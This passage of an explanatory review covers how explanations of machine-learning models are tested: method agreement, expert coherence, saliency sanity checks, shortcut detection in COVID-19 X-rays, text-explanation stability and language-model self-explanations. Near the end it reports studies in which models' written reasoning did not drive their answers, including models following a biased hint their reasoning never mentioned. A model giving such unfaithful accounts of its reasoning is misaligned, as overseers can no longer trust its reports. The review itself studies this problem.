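| Heartbeats | VQ-VAE codes with a simple network | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Welding | DLinear on raw data | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Welding | SAX codes with a simple network | 0.88 | 0.10 |

For all three sources, the model with the highest agreement did not have the best removal result, so high agreement did not identify the models whose explanations highlighted the most influential stretches. Comparisons between models are rough, however, because the removal results depend partly on how well each model performs.

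The clearest failure is DLinear, a linear model for time series, on the cutting-machine data. Its explanations had an agreement of 0.84, but no method found stretches that mattered more than random ones. The model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that takes rare classes into account, was 0.49 under random removal. Since 96% of the examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class also scores 0.49 when both classes count equally. DLinear probably did little more than that, in which case its explanations agreed even though there was hardly any reasoning to explain.

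Cosine similarity may also overstate the agreement. Some of the methods, such as RISE and the version of gradients that Hahn and colleagues used for the codes, never give negative scores, and two lists of positive numbers point in broadly the same direction even if they are unrelated. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and all the agreement values in the study lie between 0.65 and 0.90. Without the agreement between random explanations as a baseline, it is hard to say how much of a value like 0.84 reflects the model.

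### Shared mistakes

Methods can agree because they share an assumption. Suppose a bank approves a loan if guarantors cover all of it, and its model outputs the covered share, capped at 1, as f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). An applicant has two guarantors who would each cover the whole loan, so x₁ = x₂ = 1. The gradient is (0, 0) because a slightly smaller guarantee from either person would not change the output. LIME also gives (0, 0) if its altered copies stay close to the applicant. Removing one guarantor at a time has no effect either, because the other still covers the loan.

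Three methods therefore agree that neither guarantor matters, but removing both would change the output from 1 to 0. All three change the input too little to detect this. SHAP also evaluates the case with no guarantors and gives each of them 0.5, which explains the approval much better. A tester who went with the majority would reject SHAP's explanation.

Some methods agree for mathematical reasons. C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same scores when both use enough samples, so running the second adds no evidence. For a linear model such as x₁ − x₂, SHAP and integrated gradients give identical scores if both use the average input as their baseline. In the earlier example, both give x₂ half the credit for the patient's prediction. They describe the model correctly, but a doctor could not tell from their agreement that x₂ has nothing to do with the disease.

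Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply an idea from the philosophy of science to explanations of models. Scientists trust a result more when several independent methods lead to it, since each method is prone to different errors. For what the paper calls explanatory robustness, different methods must give nearly the same explanation of the same prediction, and their explanations must differ between clearly different predictions. The second condition is meant to catch methods that agree whatever the model does, as two edge detectors would.

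They also require each method to be robust by itself before it is compared with others. It should be stable and give different explanations for different cases, except where distinct cases have the same explanation. For example, the gradient of a linear model is constant, so it would otherwise fail.

The methods must also be meant to measure the same thing. The gradient and SHAP measure different properties of x₁ − x₂, so their scores for x₂ have opposite signs in the example, though both are correct. Schuster and Boge suggest transforming one method's output to make it comparable with the other's. Here, multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0.5, 0.5), the same scores as SHAP.

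These conditions rule out some accidental agreement, but not an error that all the methods share. In the guarantor example, all the methods give positive scores to an applicant whose guarantors cover 30% and 40% of the loan, so the explanations vary between clearly different cases. They are still wrong for the applicant with two full guarantees.

Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. Their paper has no experiments, and they leave open how closely their criteria track correct explanations. They propose testing this on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. A transparent model can provide such a benchmark. For the guarantor formula, the benchmark would immediately show that the three agreeing methods had missed something.

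## What agreement with experts cannot show

An explanation that matches a radiologist's outline, or gives debt the sign a loan officer expects, may still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility (their term for coherence), which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the model's reasoning. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people could check an explanation only if they already knew how the model reached its answer, and then they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, human-written explanations cannot serve as the correct answers in a test of faithfulness.

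They give the example of a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its text will read well, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's reasoning. They consider this especially dangerous in court, where a judge may act on convincing reasons for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, even though those reasons played no part in the prediction.

Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time. A user who accepts the answers with highlighted words and reverses the ones with highlighted punctuation will be right every time, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Building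 this exact system would require knowing which answers were wrong, but any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy will help users in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### The four cases in numbers

In the husky example, the model relies on either the animal or the snow, and the explanation method is either faithful or unfaithful. What we can infer from a sensible-looking heatmap depends on how common each of the four combinations is and on what unfaithful heatmaps look like. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 classifiers rely on the animal and 200 on the snow, and that the method is faithful for 70% of each group. For the other 30%, it traces outlines in the picture without using the model, and the resulting heatmap covers the animal 90% of the time.

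| Model | Explanation | Heatmaps | Look right | Look wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the animal | Faithful | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Relies on the animal | Unfaithful | 240 | 216 | 24 |
| Relies on the snow | Faithful | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Relies on the snow | Unfaithful | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| All | All | 1,000 | 830 | 170 |

In this example, a heatmap that looks right is evidence that the classifier does not rely on snow. Only 54 of the 830 heatmaps that look right (7%) come from a classifier that does, compared with 20% overall. But looking right is also slight evidence against a heatmap's faithfulness. Of the heatmaps that look right, 67% are faithful, compared with 82% of those that look wrong, because a faithful heatmap of a flawed classifier should look wrong.

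Ranking methods by coherence can therefore favour a less faithful one. On these 1,000 classifiers, a perfectly faithful method would produce 800 heatmaps that look right, while a program that always traced outlines would produce 900.

If unfaithful heatmaps instead landed in random places and covered the animal only one time in ten, 95% of the heatmaps that looked right would be faithful. So agreement with experts can be evidence of faithfulness only if a method's mistakes rarely look sensible.

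### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Some methods do produce explanations that look sensible but are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the training images. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

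Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that method's result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once.

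The bird stays visible because integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, with a black baseline, every background pixel gets a score of zero whatever the model's weights are, so the heatmap always has the shape of the digit.

Some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues traced the cause in a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. In an evenly coloured area, the pattern of active ReLU units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At the edge of an object, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the heatmap traces the object's outline.

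Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that it is a mistake to choose between methods using these checks, as had become common. The checks give higher scores to heatmaps that change more when the model's weights are randomised. Heatmaps of pure noise change completely, so they get an almost perfect score. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap must give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. In a separate test that covered up parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation check. Binder and colleagues still accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights,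 so the checks can raise doubts about a method but are a poor basis for ranking methods.

### A shortcut that heatmaps helped to expose

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unconnected with what the model is supposed to recognise, like the snow behind the wolves. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published several networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. They took 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, and X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

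The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system in Spain. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and laterality markers (letters that show the left or right side of the body). These markers looked different in the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the networks used the markers. Swapping the markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one moved the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, apparently because patients were positioned differently in the two sources. The wrong-looking heatmaps suggested these tests, which established that the networks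 used a shortcut. A doctor who saw only the heatmaps that covered the lungs would have had no reason to suspect the shortcut.

Other shortcuts may never look wrong on a heatmap. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the sharpness and contrast of an image reveal its label. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network used, but not which features of those parts. If a network relied on the sharpness of the lungs, its heatmap would cover the lungs and look right.

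In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how well explanations reveal shortcuts they had planted. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed that other networks ignored these signals. They then used structural similarity to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal. On hand X-rays with the tag, the gradient heatmap scored 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the network that ignored the tag scored higher, 0.76 against 0.71. An expert who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

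They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three explanation methods. Among those who had been warned, the rating was still 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user chooses in advance. The researchers conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that somebody already suspects, but are unreliable for discovering one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

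### Can a heatmap flag a wrong diagnosis?

Even if a model is sound overall, a doctor might hope that an odd-looking heatmap would reveal an individual mistake. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They trained both on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at three sites: NIH, Stanford Hospital, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions on 25,554 X-rays, where a decision concerned one finding on one X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

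To measure coherence without an expert's outline for every X-ray, they used a program that marks the chest region. Anatomical enrichment compares how much of the heatmap falls in this region with how large the region is:

enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the chest region covers 40% of the image and contains 60% of the attribution, the enrichment is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 1. Dividing by the size of the region accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

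Grad-CAM's hit rate on 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the Stanford X-rays with expert outlines, was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

The main question was whether enrichment could separate correct flags from false alarms. The researchers first built an error detector from the network's own confidence. It combined how far the prediction was above the threshold for flagging with how closely the predictions for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and tested it on the other half and at the other two sites. These are the results for flagged findings, where an AUROC of 0.5 is chance:

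| Network | Site | AUROC of enrichment alone | Change in the detector's AUROC from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | NIH | 0.484 | +0.0022 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.487 | −0.0087 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.0233 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.524 | +0.0002 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.536 | +0.0048 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.0017 |

Distance from the threshold alone had an AUROC between 0.607 and 0.685, which is modest but better than enrichment everywhere. The researchers also tested the detector on findings the networks had not flagged, where an error is a missed disease. Enrichment raised the AUROC there by at most 0.0076. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either kind of error at any site.

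For the convolutional network, adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi, even though enrichment alone was informative there. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more often correct. LIME and SHAP showed the same change between the two sites, so Grad-CAM was not the cause.

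Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. Suppose that flags for an enlarged heart have concentrated heatmaps and flags for fluid around the lung have diffuse ones. If 30% of the heart flags and 50% of the fluid flags are correct at one hospital, flags with concentrated heatmaps are correct less often there. If the figures at another hospital are 70% and 40%, flags with concentrated heatmaps are correct more often. But the heatmaps would not help a doctor at either hospital tell a correct heart flag from a wrong one. In the study, the median AUROC of enrichment within a single finding was close to chance, at 0.51 for NIH and 0.53 for Hanoi.

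However, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings when the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from each site. At Stanford, the AUROC rose by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for the convolutional network. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated heatmaps than correct negatives, probably because many had strong evidence in the chest that fell just short of the threshold. Refitting did not improve the detection of false alarms at any site.

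The researchers would prefer to use local labels to adjust the thresholds. With the NIH thresholds, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of oedema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it ranked the Stanford X-rays reasonably well (an AUROC of 0.83).

The poor result for false alarms makes sense given how the convolutional network works. Its final layer averages a map of evidence over the image and adds a constant to get the score for a finding, and Grad-CAM shows the positive part of that map. A confident false alarm therefore also comes from strong evidence, usually in the chest. Fewer than 3% of this network's flags, right or wrong, had an enrichment below 1. Both networks passed a version of the randomisation check, so the heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned.

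However, enrichment is a crude measure of coherence, because a heatmap over the wrong lung can score as well as one over the diseased lung. In the LENS test on mammograms, heatmaps were much better placed for correct predictions than for wrong ones, but that comparison needed a radiologist's box for each lesion, which a hospital does not have when it uses the model on a new patient. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use the heatmaps. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the supposed false alarms at that site were probably correct.

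### The case for coherence

Incoherent explanations can expose a flawed model. In the invented example above, 86% of the heatmaps that looked wrong came from classifiers that relied on snow, and DeGrave and colleagues found the markers by following the heatmaps of the COVID-19 networks. An explanation that looks wrong is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, although a plausible explanation is a poor reason to stop investigating.

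Coherence also matters to the people who use explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people cannot make sense of an implausible explanation, and so cannot use it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) instead treats plausibility as sufficient for understanding but not necessary. The COVID-19 case supports the second view, since a heatmap that highlights a laterality marker is easy to understand and is useful because it looks wrong.

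Some tasks do need explanations in terms that experts recognise. A dermatologist checking a suggested diagnosis needs to know which skin features to look at. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives such explanations. Dermatologists trusted it more than the same kind of support without explanations, and were more confident in their own diagnoses. Trust was only slightly higher when the system's explanation overlapped more with the dermatologist's own (correlation 0.087). In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a doctor told interviewers that a plausible explanation for an unexpected alert would make them reconsider, which an explanation in unfamiliar terms might not do.

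More trust helps only if the system deserves it. If every explanation is convincing, users will always accept the model's answer and will be right as often as the model alone. To do better, they need explanations that are less convincing when the model is wrong. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* therefore recommends strengthening the link between plausible explanations and correct predictions, instead of making all explanations more plausible. The system with the highlighted punctuation would pass a test of this link perfectly, so faithfulness still needs a separate test. The Hanoi results suggest that a link established at one hospital may not hold at another.

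Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility and faithfulness serve different purposes. In their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they object to making plausibility a goal because people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

### Confirmation bias

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and heatmaps make this easy because they show a location without a reason. Chanda and colleagues describe a system that diagnoses melanoma from the lower left part of a mole. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature, and assumes that the system used it. But the system may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area, so the agreement between doctor and machine may be imaginary.

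Agreement can also stop people from looking at the explanation. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, a clinician said they would open the explanation if the predicted risk differed from their own impression, but probably not if it matched. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves predictions that are right for the wrong reason unchecked. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on research into how people make sense of events and argues that they generally settle for a plausible story over an accurate one. AI models may have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible text explanations make them less reliable at judging answers.

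Developers are also at risk, since they choose which explanation methods to use. About a third of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed chose a method because its explanations looked plausible. A team that tries several methods on a flawed model and keeps the one with the most sensible heatmaps may discard the only method that would have revealed the flaw.

### When the experts' knowledge is incomplete

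Coherence tests assume that experts know what the model should be using. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that this knowledge is independent of the model, so the model's real mechanism may not match it. Experts may not expect a model to use a suppressor or a real sign of disease that nobody has described yet. A coherence test would give a heatmap of such a sign the same low score as one that highlighted a hospital tag.

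Experiments can narrow down the possibilities. Altering the highlighted region, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, shows whether the model uses it. Testing the model at other hospitals shows whether the pattern holds there, but even a pattern that holds everywhere can be a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If COVID-19 were more common among men than women in every hospital's data, a network could use sex to improve its predictions at all of them without detecting any sign of the disease.

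## Testing explanations of text and explanations written by language models

A stability test on a table or an image can change the input by arbitrarily small amounts. Text can't be changed this way, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a tester can change those numbers slightly, but the result usually corresponds to no word. Testers therefore compare a text with similar texts, such as the same sentence with a synonym or a typo, a paraphrase, or a translation into German and back. There is no exact measure of how far two texts differ in meaning, so testers can't calculate the exact ratio of change in explanation to change in input. The studies below report only how much the explanation changed.

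### Neighbours that keep the meaning

Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, call the general requirement semantic continuity. Inputs with similar meanings should get similar explanations, and the explanations should differ more as the meanings do. They tested this on images, whose content can be changed gradually. They trained a small network to tell triangles from circles, which it did without error, and made several series of pictures. In one, a triangle turned by one degree per picture. In another, a circle became a triangle over 100 pictures. They then checked whether the heatmaps from RISE, LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP differed steadily more from the first heatmap as the pictures changed.

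The rotation test may be unfair to a good method. An equilateral triangle turned by 99 degrees looks the same as one turned back by 21, so as the triangle turns, a faithful heatmap would move away from the original and then return. For models that make mistakes, Huang and colleagues use a second definition, under which the explanation must move further from the original whenever the model's confidence in the other class rises. A method is then not penalized where the model did not respond to the change. But the constant gradient of a linear model fails this definition, just as it failed Sengupta and colleagues' condition for local faithfulness.

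A sentence has no property that can be varied smoothly, like the angle of a triangle, so text studies usually compare an original with altered versions. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) search for the altered version that changes the explanation most. They start with the word that the explanation ranks highest, replace it with the synonym that changes the ranking most, and work down the list. The search ends after a fixed number of replacements or once the model's output has changed too much. The stability score is the rank correlation between the old and new rankings of the words, so a score of 1 means the order did not change.

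Yin and colleagues used 200 texts from each of three datasets. The table gives their results on Yelp reviews and news articles for BERT, a language model from 2018. Comprehensiveness tests faithfulness by measuring how far the model's performance falls when the highest-scoring words are deleted. VaPGD, their own method, moves the embeddings in several small steps towards lower confidence and scores each word by how far its embedding moved. Higher is better in every column.

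| Method | Comprehensiveness, Yelp | Stability, Yelp | Comprehensiveness, news | Stability, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.461 | 0.115 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.480 | 0.662 | 0.233 | 0.609 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.417 | 0.793 | 0.284 | 0.761 |
| Plain gradient | 0.273 | 0.798 | 0.251 | 0.843 |
| VaPGD | 0.285 | 0.832 | 0.256 | 0.869 |
| Random scores | 0.166 | −0.254 | 0.039 | −0.392 |

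Random scores have a stability below zero because the search keeps the worst ranking it finds. LIME has the highest comprehensiveness but the lowest stability of any method except random scoring. Its top words may not have changed, because stability is a correlation over the whole ranking. In a review of 120 words, perhaps ten matter, and the correlation mostly reflects the order of the other 110, whose scores are near zero. LIME's random sampling also adds some variation.

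Yin and colleagues treat stability as one kind of faithfulness, assuming that a faithful explanation should not change much between inputs that the model processes similarly. Their experiment does not test that assumption. Their paper is presumably the 2021 study on which Lee and colleagues base their case for robustness, but its results support that case only weakly, since the methods that did best on deletion did poorly on stability.

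### Typos, deletions and the top word

Companies often want to know whether the highlighted reason stays the same despite ordinary typing errors. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed each word in turn, recorded how far the model's confidence fell, and took the word with the largest fall as the explanation. They then altered the texts by swapping or deleting letters, deleting words, shuffling words, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. They measured the share of cases in which the top word changed, which they call the flip rate. The study covered three datasets and 64,800 cases.

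The top word changed in 47.5% of cases for BERT and 8.3% for Llama 70B, a much larger language model. When the predicted label stayed the same, the rates were similar, at 47.1% and 7.5%. So most of the changes in explanation did not come from changes in the predicted label.

The gap between the older and newer models nearly disappears when the alteration keeps the meaning. With synonyms and back-translation, the flip rate was about 3% for BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, and about 2% for the newer ones. With missing words, it was 83% for the older models and 20% for the newer ones. Some of those flips are unavoidable, because the researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, which removes the top word itself in up to 12% of cases on average.

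Two other features of the test could favour the large models. If a review contains several enthusiastic words, removing any single one may not change a confident model's output, because the others still support the label. All the words then tie, and the test breaks ties by picking the leftmost, which will often be the same word in both versions. Also, RoBERTa's label was 100% consistent on all three datasets, even though some of the alterations removed a fifth of the words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would also be 100% consistent, and its word scores would be mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that they compared small models of one type with large models of another, so they cannot say whether the type or the size matters.

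*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that the stability score for BERT's word scores on film-review sentences fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after paraphrasing, even where the label stayed the same.

### Scoring highlighted words

Coherence tests on text compare an explanation with a rationale, the set of words that a person marked as the reason for an answer, just as tests on medical images compare it with a radiologist's outline. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and co-authors published in 2020, collects text datasets with rationales and scores explanations against them.

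Take the review "A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending deeply moving", which a model classifies as positive. An annotator marks five words: "acting", "superb", "ending", "deeply" and "moving". The explanation highlights four: "superb", "moving", "slow" and "deeply". Three words are in both sets. Precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotator marked, 3/4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of marked words that the explanation found, 3/5 = 0.60. Token F1 combines them:

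F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

This is the Dice score applied to words, and the IoU would be 3/6 = 0.50. As with heatmaps, the result depends on the cut-off. Suppose the method's full ranking begins "superb", "moving", "slow", "deeply", "start", "acting", "but", "ending":

| Words highlighted | Shared with the annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
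| Top 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Top 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Top 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| All 13 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Highlighting the whole sentence scores almost as well as highlighting only two words, both correct. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids choosing a cut-off by combining the precision at every level of recall. One common way to compute it is to average the precision each time the ranking reaches a marked word, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.63)/5 = 0.81. A random order would average about 0.50 for this sentence, so 0.81 is less impressive than it looks. In long texts with few marked words, the random score is close to the share of words that the annotator marked.

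The word "slow" lowers the explanation's precision somewhat, although the model may well have used it as evidence against a positive label. Yin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the model classifies a sentence as positive although it contains the verb "hate". Deleting "hate" would hardly affect the prediction, but replacing it with a more negative verb might reverse the prediction. Whether the word belongs in the explanation therefore depends on what the explanation is meant to show.

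Explanations that score each word separately leave out how words relate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of checking a claim against a piece of evidence, where it matters that "Rodney" appears in both. Some methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases instead.

Grammar can sometimes show which word an explanation should highlight, without the need for annotators. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the last noun indicates that "with" belongs to "saw". If the sentence ended in "a tail", "with" would belong to "cat". Yin and colleagues took 100 ambiguous sentences of this kind and checked how highly each explanation method ranked the deciding noun for a program that analyses sentence structure. Plain gradients and VaPGD tended to rank it near the top. Yin and colleagues reason that the program must rely on that noun, but the program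 could instead have learned that "with" usually attaches to the verb. Replacing the noun and checking whether the analysis changes would show whether the program relies on it in each sentence.

### Explanations in the model's own words

A language model can also explain its own answers in prose, which researchers call self-explanation. For example, it can say whether a bank should lend to an applicant and give a reason. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer.

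A tester can ask the same question several times, which tests determinism, or reword the question, which tests stability. Testing stability also requires repeating the same wording, as a baseline. If explanations of the same wording differ by 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and explanations of different wordings differ by 0.30, the rewording has almost no effect of its own. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, should remove the random variation. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses this setting to measure how often a model gives its most common answer across paraphrases. But some variation can remain. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, cites work by Atil and co-authors that found accuracy differences of up to 15% between identical runs on settings meant to make the output repeatable.

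Rewording often changes the answer too. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that models' overall accuracy changed only modestly across paraphrases, but the share of questions on which a model switched between right and wrong answers reached more than 23%. A tester who compares explanations without separating them by answer would mistake these switches for unstable explanations. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

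*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two by scoring the answers first and then comparing the reasoning only among runs that reached the most common answer. The agreement score for answers is

C = 1 − H / log(number of different answers)

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If eight of ten runs refuse the loan and two approve it, H is 0.50, log 2 is 0.69 and C is only 0.28, though 80% of the runs agree. The tester then sets the two approvals aside and compares the eight refusals. If six blame debt and two blame income, 12 of the 28 possible pairs give different reasons.

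To compare two reasons, the tester needs a distance between texts. *RobustExplain* (2026), which tests explanations of product recommendations after altering the user's history, gives most weight to the overlap between the words of the two explanations, whatever their order. By that measure, "debt, not income, lowered the score" and "income, not debt, lowered the score" are identical. The test for silent reasoning failures instead splits each explanation into single claims and uses a separate model to estimate whether each claim implies the other:

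distance = 1 − ½ · (probability that c implies c′ + probability that c′ implies c)

The distance is near 0 for paraphrases and near 1 for contradictions. It is about 0.5 when one statement implies the other but not the reverse, as "the applicant owes £15,000" implies "the applicant has debts".

### Same verdict, different reasons

Shergadwala's experiment shows how much a language model's reasons can vary while its answer stays the same. Companies use language models as judges to check whether other models followed their instructions. In the study, four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements from invented staff profiles, and the same four judged all the texts. The judges answered yes/no questions about each text, with a written justification, in 90 runs at temperature zero. The experiment tests determinism, since nothing in the input changed.

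On average, verdicts on the same text agreed in more than 99% of runs for every type of question. To compare the justifications, the study extracted the key content of each, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped near-identical ones. The reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group:

| Question for the judge | Reasoning stability, 5 runs | Reasoning stability, all 90 runs |
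|---|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 33% | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 42% | 35% |
| Is the review in valid JSON, a data format? | 69% | 88% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 84% | 83% |
| Does the review use the required phrase for the growth area? | 99% | 99% |

The word counts are the clearest failure. A judge would report 185 words in one run and 192 in another. Both totals are under 200, so the verdict stayed the same, but at most one can be right. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything a program can check exactly.

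The low score for the career statement is less worrying. One run might cite "transform" as an action-oriented word and the next might cite "lead". If both words are in the text, both justifications are true, but the measure counts them as different reasoning. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs the largest group always holds at least 20%, so a score of 33% is close to the minimum, while with 90 runs the minimum is about 1%. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count better.

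Testers can reduce harmless variation in explanations by restricting the vocabulary. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models to rank the factors behind their answers and found that the rankings changed less between repeated queries when the prompt fixed the names of the factors. It also tried four prompts that made models construct or check their explanations more carefully, but none consistently improved the match between a factor's rank and how necessary it was for the answer.

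A model's written reasoning may be perfectly stable and still have had no influence on its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which Lanham and co-authors cut models' written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. In experiments by Turpin and co-authors, models followed a biased hint in the prompt that their reasoning never mentioned.

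### What one reference answer leaves out

Researchers usually measure the coherence of a self-explanation by asking people to rate it or by comparing it with a human-written explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a position paper that these scores don't account for who is judging. A patient may find a diagnosis full of technical terms convincing, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend considering the judge's expertise when collecting ratings.

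They also object to using a single human explanation as the standard, because people explain the same decision differently, especially when the task is ambiguous. In hate-speech detection, for example, annotators with different backgrounds and values may disagree about both the label and the reason for it, so using a single reference treats one of several valid views as the only correct one.

Suppose a second annotator of the film review marks only "superb", "deeply" and "moving". The explanation with four highlighted words scored 0.67 against the first annotator, but it scores 0.86 against the second. The two annotators' F1 with each other is 0.75, so the explanation scores below human agreement against the first annotator and above it against the second.

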